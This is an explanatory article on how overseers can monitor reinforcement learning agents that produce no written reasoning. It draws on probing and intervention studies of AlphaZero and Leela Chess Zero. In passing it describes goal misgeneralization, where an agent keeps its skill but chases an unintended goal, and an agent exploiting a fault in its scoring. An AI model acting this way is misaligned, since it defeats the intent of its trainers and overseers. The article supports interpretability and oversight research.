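# Overseeing reinforcement learning agents without chain-of-thought or self-report

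## What an overseer needs to know about an agent that does not explain itself

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The agent acts, receives a number that scores what happened, and adjusts so that actions that led to high scores become more likely, without being shown the right action. Researchers have trained agents this way to play chess, Go and Atari video games, and to control robots. Some play better than the best humans, but they output only their moves.

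Overseers must decide whether an agent is safe to run. When the agent does not explain itself, they cannot ask it for its reasons, but they can watch it act, change its surroundings, or measure something inside it. A *readout* is a quantity taken from inside an agent and interpreted as information about what the agent sees, aims at or will do. A readout's usefulness depends on the kind of agent and on what the overseer needs to find out.

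### A small agent, worked by hand

In one example, a robot moves left, right, up or down on a grid of six squares, one square at a time. It gains 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 10 for falling into the hazard, and either event ends the episode. Every other move earns nothing.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | A | B | Goal (+10) |
| Bottom row | C | D | Hazard (−10) |

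When the robot tries to go up from D, it reaches B four times out of five and slides right into the hazard the other time. All other moves work as intended.

The robot's *policy* is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. For this grid, the policy could be a short table ("on D, go left"). In a chess or Atari agent, the policy is a neural network, and nobody can read the rule from the network.

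Training pushes the policy towards a high *return*, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses the example of a drone that relays a wireless signal to show why later rewards matter. Hovering over a crowd of users gives the highest immediate reward, but if the battery is low, flying off to recharge may give a higher return.

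A *value estimate* is the agent's prediction of the return from a state, or from taking a particular action in that state, in which case it goes by the name of a Q-value. Put the robot on D with $\gamma = 0.9$. The safe route runs left, up, right, right, and the 10 points arrive on the fourth move, after three steps of discounting:

$$Q(D, \text{left}) = 0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$$

The short route is up, then right. From B the next move reaches the goal, so B is worth 10, and one step earlier that is worth 9. The robot gets there with probability 0.8 and otherwise loses 10 at once:

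$$Q(D, \text{up}) = 0.8 \times 9 + 0.2 \times (-10) = 5.2$$

So the better policy takes the detour. The second sum used only the immediate reward and the value of the next square. This relation holds for every state and is called the Bellman equation. Many RL algorithms learn by comparing the value estimate for one step with the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step, and reducing the difference.

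If $\gamma$ is changed to 0.5 and everything else stays the same, the detour is worth $0.5^3 \times 10 = 1.25$ and the short route $0.8 \times 5 - 2 = 2$, so the robot takes the short route past the hazard. Someone who only watches it go up from D cannot tell whether it discounts the future steeply, puts too small a penalty on the hazard, or never learned about the slide. Reading the two Q-values would narrow down the explanations but not settle which is right, because different mistakes can produce the same pair of numbers.

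### Agents that plan and agents that do not

The hand calculation relied on knowing where each move leads. Some agents learn this too, using a *world model*, a simulator that predicts what follows from an action. Running the world model forward gives a *rollout*, a sequence of predicted steps such as "left, up, right, right, 10 points".

Go and chess have far too many possible rollouts to try them all, so the agent must choose which to explore. *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) does this by growing a tree of possible futures from the current position. Each pass mostly follows branches that have scored well so far, but sometimes visits branches it has hardly tried. At the edge of the tree, it adds a new position and estimates the outcome from there, either by playing on with a simple policy or by using a learned value estimate. It then uses the result to update the score of every move on the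 path. When time runs out, the agent typically plays the most-visited move, then searches again from the next position. The sequence of moves it favoured is therefore its current intention, which can change one step later.

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) sorts agents by whether and how they plan. *Explicit planners* use a simulator or a world model before they act. MuZero runs Monte Carlo tree search over a model it has learned, and Thinker learns how to use its world model. *Implicit planners* have no world model or search procedure but behave as though they planned. The standard example is DRC, a network that processes each observation several times before it moves. It does well at Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets where one careless push can make the level unsolvable, and it does even better with extra processing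 steps. *Non-planning agents* have none of these mechanisms and tend to do poorly on such puzzles. The paper's example is IMPALA, a common trial-and-error learner.

The line between implicit planners and non-planners is the uncertain one, because it is based on behaviour, and an agent with many learned rules of thumb might look as if it were planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition, under which an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. An agent can meet all three conditions without a separate world model, but showing that it does requires examining its internals.

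Where an overseer can look for a plan depends on the kind of agent. An explicit planner stores its imagined moves in a format its designers chose, so the designers can print them. An implicit planner's plan, if it has one, is in its *activations*, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input, and someone has to decode it. A non-planning agent may have no plan to decode. Chung and colleagues suspect that its activations may be little more than a compact description of the present state.

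### Why there is no text to read

The robot's network takes in the grid and puts out four numbers, one for each move, and perhaps a fifth for the value of its square. None of these outputs stands for a word. The reward depends on which squares the robot reaches, so training never favours one sentence over another. The same holds for agents whose outputs are chess moves, joystick positions or motor commands. (Developers also use RL to train language models, but there the actions are themselves pieces of text.)

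An agent that does not explain itself lacks two kinds of text that are easily confused, reasoning traces and self-reports. A *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is what a language model writes while it works towards an answer or action. Later words depend on earlier ones, so the trace can be part of the process that produces the result. A *self-report* is what a model writes when somebody asks about its behaviour, aims or inner workings. Suppose a model in a text adventure writes "the left door is trapped" and then goes right. That sentence is part of its trace. If a player later asks why it went right, the reply is a self-report, and the model may write it without access to whatever determined its choice.

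Reasoning traces and self-reports both raise the question of *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation reflects the computation that produced the behaviour. Overseers of language models monitor reasoning traces despite doubts about their faithfulness. Self-reports need their own checks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, treats models that interpret themselves as a separate line of research with its own validation procedures.

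Engineers could add a text generator to a game-playing agent to give the overseer written explanations. But the generator would be a second system that had learned to produce them, and someone would still have to check what it wrote against the agent.

### Finding information, and finding out whether the agent uses it

Without text, overseers rely heavily on *probes*, which are small models trained to predict a chosen concept from a network's activations. To train a probe, researchers run the agent's network on many inputs without changing it and record the activations at some layer. They label each input for the concept, such as whether the hazard is directly to the right, and train the probe to predict the label from the activations. Then they test it on new inputs.

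A high score may not mean that the network learned to represent the hazard. The whole grid is in the robot's input, so even an untrained network may carry enough of it for a probe to locate the hazard. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews such comparisons for language-processing networks and reports that probes recover significant information from random features. A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. John Hewitt and Percy Liang check for this by shuffling the labels at random and training the probe again. If it scores nearly as well on the shuffled labels, it was memorizing. Simple linear probes do better on this check than more complex ones. For their Sokoban agent, Bush and colleagues instead train a second set of probes on the raw observation. If the probes on the activations do much better, the agent's network has computed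 something that was not already easy to extract from the board.

If the probe passes, the network contains the information in a usable form, but the agent may still ignore it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls this distinction between availability and causal use well established, and the experiments Belinkov collects support it. In one, researchers built training data in which a property never varied, which made it useless for the task, but probes could still detect it. In another, Yanai Elazar and colleagues erased properties such as parts of speech from a language model's activations. Erasing some properties that a probe could read very well made little difference to the model's predictions. An earlier team, however, adjusted a model's activations to strengthen what a probe read as singular or plural, and the model got better at sentences that test whether verbs agree with their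 subjects. These experiments all used language models, but the same reasoning applies to other networks, so overseers need to check case by case whether an agent uses the information a probe finds.

Settling it takes an *intervention*, a deliberate change made to see what causes the behaviour. An overseer can change the input (paint the hazard out of the picture), the environment (move the goal to A), or the activations. For the robot on D, changing the activations means overwriting the pattern the probe reads as "hazard to the right" with the pattern for "no hazard". If the robot then takes the short route, the pattern affected its choice. If it still goes left, it may not have been using the pattern, or it may also store the same information elsewhere, so a null result is weaker evidence than a positive one.

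### Five questions to put to any readout

An overseer needs to be able to predict what the agent will do. Having the policy is not enough because, as Chung and colleagues point out, it gives an action for each state, but nobody knows yet which states will come up. A method for predicting the agent's behavior should be compared with a forecast from the current state and action alone, since these often make the agent's next steps obvious. A missed warning lets harm through, while a false alarm may shut down an agent that was about to do nothing wrong.

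An overseer needs to know what the agent is aiming at, and an accurate forecast of its actions may not show this. *BXRL* (2026), which pools three earlier surveys of explanation methods for RL, lists what the agent is optimizing and how it generally makes decisions as separate things to explain. If the goal is in the top right corner throughout training, "reach the goal" and "reach the top right corner" earn the same reward and require the same moves. Their value estimates could also match. The two policies behave differently only when someone moves the goal. An agent that then heads competently for the empty corner shows *goal misgeneralization*, meaning it has kept its skill but pursues something its trainers did not intend.

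An overseer needs to know whether a readout drives the agent's behaviour or only accompanies it. The visit counts in Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) drive it by design, because the agent uses them to select its move. For a probe's output, an intervention is needed to show this. The same is true of a *saliency map*, a heat map of the parts of an image to which the agent's output is most sensitive, if someone wants to claim that the agent acts on the object under the bright patch. A readout that only accompanies the behaviour may stop tracking it when conditions change, which is probably when the overseer needs it most.

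Probes are inherently weak at revealing things nobody thought to look for, because someone must name the concept and label examples before training starts. A probe for "hazard to the right", for example, will not reveal that the robot has learned to exploit a fault in the scoring. Belinkov notes that choosing concepts in advance can bias the conclusions towards what researchers already thought relevant. He found one isolated attempt to avoid this, a method that sorts activations into clusters without anyone specifying what each should mean. It recovered some familiar categories and also some that the usual datasets do not label.

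An overseer needs to know how much access and expert labour a method requires. Some methods, described in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), treat the agent as a black box and work from its observed behaviour. HIGHLIGHTS also needs Q-values, which it uses to pick out the moments where the choice of action makes a large difference. On the grid, it would flag D, where left has a Q-value of 7.29 and right has one of −10. The forecasts of Chung and colleagues assume full access to the agent's inner computations while it is running, which an outside auditor may not get. The labour varies widely too. Bush and colleagues ran the Sokoban agent for 3,000 episodes to train their probes. They could take the labels from the record of what the agent went on to do, but they first had to guess which concepts it might plan with. Researchers have also tested AlphaZero's chess network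 for human concepts, which requires someone to turn notions like king safety into definitions a computer can score.

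## AlphaZero: testing a chess network for human concepts

AlphaZero, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. With its search running, it plays all three at a superhuman level. Its training did not reward it for representing positions in the terms chess players use, such as king safety or a threatened queen. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, tested whether its activations contained those concepts anyway. If they had found no trace of human concepts, any explanation of AlphaZero's play in human terms would have been a rationalization added afterwards.

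### The network without its search

AlphaZero is an explicit planner that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes a position and outputs a policy (a probability for every possible move) and a value estimate (the expected result, between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win). The search then uses both outputs to choose a move. McGrath and colleagues examined only the network. The network's most probable move is often a good guide to what AlphaZero will play, but the search can choose a different one.

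The input is a stack of 8×8 grids that mark where each kind of piece stands, now and in the seven preceding positions. It passes through 20 blocks, each of which computes a correction from the previous block's output and adds it to that output. Each block produces 256 numbers per square, or 16,384 activations in all. The filters inside a block cover only 3×3 squares, so information about a bishop in one corner takes several blocks to reach the opposite corner. After the last block, the network splits into a *policy head* and a *value head*, small final stages that each compute one of its two outputs.

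During training, AlphaZero plays itself with 800 search simulations per move, and the network learns to predict the search's move preferences and the result of the game. The team trained the network for a million steps and saved a copy, called a checkpoint, every thousand steps, so they could follow a concept from before it appeared.

### From a chess idea to a probe

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. The simplest kind gives 1 or 0:

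$$c(\text{position}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the player to move has both bishops} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The researchers took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with hand-written evaluation rules. These include scores for material, mobility, threats and king safety, and a total score that combines them. The king safety score accounts for the number and type of pieces attacking the squares around the king, the pawns sheltering it and several penalties. The researchers wrote another 116 concepts themselves, most of them more specific. One records whether the player to move can capture the opponent's queen. Another, the mate threat, records whether the opponent could give checkmate at once if it were their turn.

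The positions came from 100,000 human games. After removing duplicates, the team sampled 100,000 positions to train each probe for a graded concept, 30,000 to tune it and 30,000 to test it. For yes-or-no concepts, they balanced the examples so that half were positive. This left fewer positions for rare concepts, though never fewer than 50,363.

A probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant. If $\mathbf{z}_n$ holds the activations for position $n$ and $c_n$ is the concept's true value there, training looks for the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and constant $b$ that minimize

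$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{z}_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1 + \lambda|b|$$

The first term is the average squared error. The second is the sum of the sizes of all the weights, multiplied by $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a weight of 0.5 adds 0.005 to the total, so it is worth keeping only if it reduces the error by at least that much. Most weights end up at zero, which makes the probe *sparse*. Without this penalty, a probe with 16,384 activations as inputs could fit chance patterns in the training data. For yes-or-no concepts, the weighted sum also goes through a function that maps it to a value between 0 and 1.

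To score a probe on a graded concept, the team used the coefficient of determination:

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of squared errors of the probe}}{\text{sum of squared errors from always guessing the average}}$$

Take four invented positions, with scores in pawns:

| Position | Stockfish score | Probe's prediction | Squared error | Squared error of guessing 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −2 | 1 | 9 |
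| B | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | +1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | +3 | +1 | 4 | 9 |

The average score is 0, so $r^2 = 1 - 5/20 = 0.75$. The probe removes three quarters of the squared error, but it is still two pawns off on position D. A fairly high $r^2$ is weak evidence that the probe is accurate on any single position, which matters to an overseer who wants to understand one move. For yes-or-no concepts, the team rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. A probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

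The team ran two of the usual controls. They trained probes on the raw input, to see how much the network had added, and trained others to predict a random number assigned to each position. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) report in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, the journal version of the study, that the random targets scored zero everywhere. They also point out that the method already includes another baseline, because the checkpoint at step zero is an untrained network.

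The network computes its activations from the board, so they cannot contain information the board lacks. But it can make that information easier to use, as decrypting a photograph does, by rearranging it so that a weighted sum can extract it. The rise in $r^2$ from the input to a later block measures this change.

### What appeared, when and where

For each concept, the team trained a separate probe at every block and at many checkpoints, then plotted the scores as a grid. They call these grids *what-when-where plots* because each shows what concept the probes could predict, when in training they could predict it, and where in the network.

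Stockfish's total score could be predicted surprisingly well from the network's activations. After ten blocks, $r^2$ exceeded 0.75 in every network trained for 64,000 steps or more. It was very low early in training, started to rise substantially only after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000. For many other concepts, prediction accuracy began to rise at about 32,000 steps. In most cases, accuracy increased over roughly the first ten blocks and then stayed flat. McGrath and colleagues infer that the later blocks choose between moves or compute features missing from their list of concepts. A second training run from a different random start produced very similar plots.

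The mate threat kept becoming easier to predict throughout the network. Because a mate threat concerns what the opponent could do next, the team concluded that the network looks at least one move ahead before any search begins. Other researchers have since studied look-ahead more directly in the chess program Leela Chess Zero.

Some concepts, such as the number of pieces on each side, are easy to predict from the raw input, so a high score for them shows nothing about the network. Other concepts were hard to predict. The best score was low for the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as their only bishop, although Stockfish penalizes bishops for sharing a colour with pawns. A few concepts scored near zero throughout. A disproportionate share of the failures involved pawns. Counting pawns across the whole board takes many weights, and a sparse probe is penalized for each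 one, so these failures don't show that AlphaZero ignores pawns.

The concepts that became harder to detect are more worrying for an overseer. In well-trained networks, probes for threats, material and Stockfish's "imbalance" score (which rewards combinations such as a pair of bishops) were most accurate at an early block, then dropped sharply. The network may use this information and discard it, or store it later in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. Anyone who inspected only the last layer would have missed it. The threats score also became easier to predict from AlphaZero's activations for part of training, then harder as the program grew stronger. A probe that an overseer had checked on a weaker version could have lost accuracy on a stronger one, with no change to the probe or to the definition of a threat.

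### When the probe was wrong about the queen

McGrath and colleagues looked at what the total-score probe's largest errors had in common. They took the top 0.05% of squared errors from the probe at block 10 of the final network, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of these, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

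The probe's errors come from a difference in how the two programs search. Stockfish extends its search when pieces are being exchanged, so its evaluation rules can ignore a capture that is about to happen. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange of queens, so its network has to account for the next capture when it evaluates the position. The probe had learned to predict Stockfish's score from activations that seem to include the coming capture, and its predictions were wrong where that capture mattered most.

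This was the first combination of concept, block and checkpoint that the team examined, and they did not adjust the cutoff to get a neater result. It is still one example, and they expect many probe errors to be ordinary failures of fit. The example matters for oversight because the errors revealed something nobody had included in the concept. That was possible only because chess players could look at a handful of boards and see the hanging queen.

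### Explaining the value estimate

McGrath and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction from a probe and tried to predict the value head's output from human concepts. They computed the concepts from the board, gave each one a weight and squeezed the sum into the range of the value estimate:

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{c} + b)$$

Suppose the only concepts are the differences between the players' pawn counts and knight counts, with invented weights of 0.1 and 0.3 and a constant of zero. A player who is a knight up and a pawn down gets $\tanh(0.3 - 0.1)$, or about 0.20, a slight advantage. The team fitted weights like these to 100,000 positions at each checkpoint, minimizing the average absolute error.

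With piece counts alone, the weights settled after 128,000 steps near the values that beginners learn from books for pieces such as the rook and queen. AlphaZero had learned these values from the results of its own games. The team then used six of Stockfish's scores, rescaled to make their weights comparable. Material began to have an effect at 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000 on, about when probes began to find many of the same concepts in the activations. Space (the safe squares a player controls in the centre) gained a small weight late in training, and imbalance got a small negative weight.

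Kramnik provided a check based on the moves themselves rather than on probes. Before he saw the other results, he studied 100 games between each pair of successive checkpoints. He thought the 16,000-step version lost to the 32,000-step version because it misjudged material in complicated exchanges. The 32,000-step version in turn lost to the 64,000-step version mainly because of king safety, as it underestimated its opponent's attacks and overrated its own. The weights grew in broadly the same order. This is one expert's impression, so the evidence is informal.

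A set of weights like this is the study's closest description of what AlphaZero treats as important. However, the weights summarize many positions, and the concepts overlap. A player with more active pieces often has more threats too, so the regression divides the credit between them. The formula also does not show how the value head calculates its number, because a different calculation that usually gives similar results would produce similar weights.

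Knowing which concepts a network has learned is also not enough to predict much of its behaviour. In the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening, two of four training runs came to favour the Berlin Defence, with probabilities of 92.8% and 88.9%. The other two gave it 5.5% and 7.7% and preferred to advance a pawn to a6. The two replies are about equally good according to chess theory, so neither choice is a fault. But an overseer could not have predicted which one a run would play from knowing that it had learned material, mobility and king safety.

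### Limits that the probing study admits

McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, which does not establish whether the network uses a concept. A probe may also have detected something that merely tends to accompany the concept in human games. Testing the probe on new positions will not reveal this error if the two also occur together in those positions.

An intervention could test whether the network responds to a particular fact about a position, but in chess it is hard to change one fact alone. Suppose Black's queen stands between White's rook and Black's king, and the rook can take it. An overseer who wants to know whether the network responds to "White can capture the queen" would need to change only that fact, but moving the queen off the line also puts the king in check. The overseer could instead alter the activations directly, but this may produce a pattern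 that never occurs in play, and the network's outputs might then mean very little.

There is also no value of $r^2$ above which a concept counts as present. The authors find a sharp rise during training more convincing than any fixed threshold, but admit that this is a matter of intuition. A low score is ambiguous too. "Threats" combines a list of threats with Stockfish's estimate of how serious each one is, so the network may detect every threat but weigh them differently. Sparsity can also lower the score. Suppose the network marks a capturable queen with an activation on the queen's square. A sparse probe might keep only the weights for squares where queens are most often captured, and score poorly even though the activations contain all the information.

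The remaining limit, which would matter most to an overseer, is that the probes could find only the 209 concepts people had supplied. The team tried to get around this by compressing each block's activations into 36 recurring patterns without naming any in advance. A few could be interpreted, such as one in the third block that seemed to count how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Most of the patterns in the later blocks, which are closest to the choice of move, remained unexplained.

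### Looking for concepts that nobody wrote down

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) addressed that limit. They set out to find ideas in AlphaZero that human players lack and teach them to some of the world's best players. Their method starts from choices AlphaZero made instead of definitions people wrote.

They first collected positions where the final AlphaZero and a slightly weaker checkpoint preferred different moves, on the assumption that the difference reflects something learned late. This gave them 3,974 positions. For each one, the search supplies a line of play that AlphaZero chose and others that it explored and rated clearly lower. If the chosen line is better for a reason, some pattern in the activations should be stronger along it than along the rejected ones. The team looked for such a pattern as a list of weights $\mathbf{v}$, one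 for each activation:

$$\min_{\mathbf{v}} \lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^+_t \ge \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^-_t \quad \text{for every step } t \le T$$

Here $\mathbf{z}^+_t$ holds the activations $t$ steps into the chosen line, and $\mathbf{z}^-_t$ those of a rejected line at the same step. In a network with just two activations, for example, these might be (2, 5) and (3, 5) over two steps of the chosen line, and (1, 5) and (1, 6) over the same steps of the rejected one. The first activation is higher on the chosen line at both steps, so $\mathbf{v} = (1, 0)$ satisfies the conditions. The second is lower at the second step, so $(0, 1)$ does not. In practice the inequalities need a margin, because otherwise weights of zero would satisfy them. To capture plans that avoid something, the team reversed the inequality. They also compared the chosen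 line with rejected ones that branched off at later moves, which leaves fewer accidental solutions.

This produces many vectors, and a vector that fits the lines from one position may not generalize to others, so the team first filtered them by *teachability*. For each vector, they found other positions where the chosen line scored higher on it than a rejected line. Their student was an older checkpoint that agreed with the final AlphaZero on the best move in fewer than a fifth of these positions. They trained it to match AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. In the examples they plot, the student improved much more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors.

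The second filter was *novelty*. The team recorded activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and measured how many independent directions each set contained. The counts were almost equal at the input (728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for the human games), but at the last layer before the network splits, they were 8,269 and 7,857. The team kept a vector only if they could reconstruct it better from the directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in the human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors and left fewer than 2% of the original ones.

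This novelty filter compares samples of games as AlphaZero's network represents them, so a concept that passes it may not be new to human players. A grandmaster may already know an idea that rarely appears in a sample of human games, or that the network encodes in an unfamiliar way.

Schut and colleagues also tried the kind of intervention that the earlier study had only discussed. They used puzzles that chess players had grouped by strategic theme, found a vector for each theme and pushed the network's activations in that direction. The network then solved more of the puzzles on that theme, so the vectors did affect its choice of move. The gain was larger for vectors that had done better on test positions. In a calibration run on two themes, the score at one policy layer fell from about 59 with a gentle push to 40 with the strongest, which supports the earlier worry about unnatural activations.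 The published test covers only themes that people had already labelled. The evidence for the new concepts is that another network could learn from the examples.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The human students were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but their scores are reported anonymously. Each worked at home on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round. They spent two hours choosing moves for the first puzzles, one hour studying AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and two hours solving new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move and the player's notes did not give a wrong reason for it. The counts in brackets are calculated from the percentages and the number of puzzles.

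| Player | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Everyone improved, though player 4 did so by a single puzzle.

In one successful case, a player scored zero out of four on a concept before the lesson and two out of four afterwards. In an early puzzle on this concept, White had to develop a bishop. The player put it on the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, so that Black would chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king, and in one line this made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen several moves later. The player called the idea clever after seeing the analysis. With another concept,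 the player found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a new position afterwards.

It is hard to say what caused the grandmasters' improvement because, unlike the student networks, they had no comparison group trained on random positions. Some of the gain could have come from learning what sort of move AlphaZero tends to play, such as a quiet regrouping where a human would attack, rather than from learning any particular concept. The authors acknowledge that the second set of puzzles may have been easier. They also mention that the scores may understate what players learned, because players sometimes wrote down AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, which counted as wrong.

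Agreement with AlphaZero is also an imperfect measure of chess understanding. In one drawn endgame, several moves were about equally good, and the player picked a different one from AlphaZero. In another, AlphaZero forced an immediate draw. The grandmaster objected that a human would play on, since Black risked nothing and White might make a mistake. Schut and colleagues trace this to AlphaZero's training, which gives no extra reward for a draw that is difficult for the opponent or for a quick win. The players' comments revealed a difference in aims that the concept vectors were not designed to detect.

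An overseer can also treat the grandmasters' scores as a test of how well people can predict AlphaZero's moves. After an hour with its analysis, the four grandmasters, who were among the strongest judges available, could predict its move in slightly under half of these positions. The team had deliberately chosen hard positions, where a strong earlier checkpoint would have gone wrong, so agreement would presumably be higher in ordinary ones.

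In the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) say their results suggest an improvement. They say the method might work for other systems but do not try it on any. They also warn that the concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them.

### What an overseer would know about one move

In their main example, White's queen and rooks are attacking a weakened black king. Most strong players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue the attack, and the grandmaster who received the puzzle chose that move. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to c1, so that it and other pieces can move to the opposite side of the board.

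An overseer could get the move from AlphaZero's ordinary outputs, without any probe. The search also gives the plan, in which the queen heads for c4, a rook goes to e1, a bishop to a4 and a pawn to e5, and White ends up better. The grandmasters studied this in ordinary chess notation during their hour of teaching.

Probes like those of McGrath and colleagues would add estimates of mobility, threats, king safety and the total score. Each estimate describes a single position, so the overseer would have to compare the estimates from before and after the queen's retreat. The retreat takes immediate pressure off the black king, so the estimates for threats and king safety would probably be worse for AlphaZero afterwards. The overseer could then see that AlphaZero was giving something up, but would still need the search to see what it was getting in return.

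The vector found by Schut and colleagues groups this position with others in which AlphaZero does something similar. The journal version describes the common idea, roughly, as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. This grouping gives the overseer more examples to study and perhaps a better chance of predicting the next such retreat. The experiments don't show whether AlphaZero would still have moved its queen to c1 if the vector had been removed from its activations.

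## Leela Chess Zero: a plan found inside the network and then overruled

Researchers have used interventions to test what drives the moves of Leela Chess Zero, an engine modelled on AlphaZero with publicly available networks. Leela normally combines its network with Monte Carlo tree search, but most of these experiments turn the search off and let the network pick a move from a single pass over the board. A bot that played this way, with a slightly smaller Leela network, reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess, which is far better than most amateurs but below the best humans.

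The network might play this well by applying a huge number of rules of thumb to the current position, or it might have learned to work out what happens several moves later. If it has learned to look ahead, part of the engine's plan is in the network's activations, and an overseer who reads only the search tree will miss it. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for such a plan in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They add that networks that learn to run their own optimization could pose new risks, and suggest Leela as a toy setting for studying them.

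### One slot for each square

Leela's network is a transformer, the design behind most language models. It has one position for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model has one for each piece of text. It has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and each layer produces 768 activations per square. The score of a move depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve, so they looked there.

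Squares exchange information through *attention heads*, 24 in each layer. Each head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares, that set how much information passes from one square to the other.

The team started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line. They count each player's turn as a move, so the second move is the opponent's reply and the third is the player's follow-up. To remove puzzles that rules of thumb might solve, they dropped any in which a much smaller Leela network gave one of the player's moves a probability above 10%. They kept a puzzle only if the full network gave each of the player's moves at least 50% and the small network could easily predict the opponent's reply. About 22,500 puzzles remained. The results therefore apply to difficult tactical positions that the network solves, and may not hold for quiet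 positions.

### Swapping activations between two boards

In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. To find where the network stores the information it relies on, the team used *activation patching*. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a corrupted copy with one small change, such as a missing pawn. Then they reran the original puzzle, replacing the activations of one square at one layer with those from the corrupted copy. If this made the correct move less likely, the network was using information stored on that square at that layer.

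The change to the board has to be subtle, because an obvious one would affect computation throughout the network. The team chose changes that ruined the best move according to the full network but hardly affected the small network's output. This isolates whatever the full network detects that the small one does not.

They measured each effect in log odds:

$$\text{log odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Among squares other than the changed one and the landing squares of the first and third moves, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. In the example, the changed square matters most in the early layers, h4 (where the rook will give mate) in the middle layers, and g6 (where the knight is about to land) in the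 last layers.

### How a later move reaches the present one

Information has to move from h4 to g6 within the network, and one attention head in layer 12, L12H12, often gives a large weight to this link from the third move's landing square to the first's. When the team set that single weight to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. A fall of 1.5 would lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

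Other heads seem to compute what a future move would achieve. Of the network's 360 heads, the team identified 22 whose weights follow the moves of a knight, 27 that follow a bishop and 29 that follow a rook. If the third move brings a rook to h4, for example, the rook heads could pass on what a rook would attack from there. When the team stopped the heads for the matching piece from carrying information out of the third move's landing square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

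The team also trained a probe to find the third move. Unlike the linear probes used on AlphaZero, this *bilinear* probe compares two squares, much as an attention head does:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \text{softmax}_y\left(\mathbf{h}_y^\top U^\top V\, \mathbf{h}_{t_1}\right)$$

Here $t_1$ and $t_3$ are the landing squares of the first and third moves, $\mathbf{h}_y$ holds the activations on square $y$, and $U$ and $V$ are learned tables of weights. The probe scores all 64 squares against the first move's landing square, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Using activations from after layer 12, the probe identified the third move's landing square in 92% of test puzzles, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

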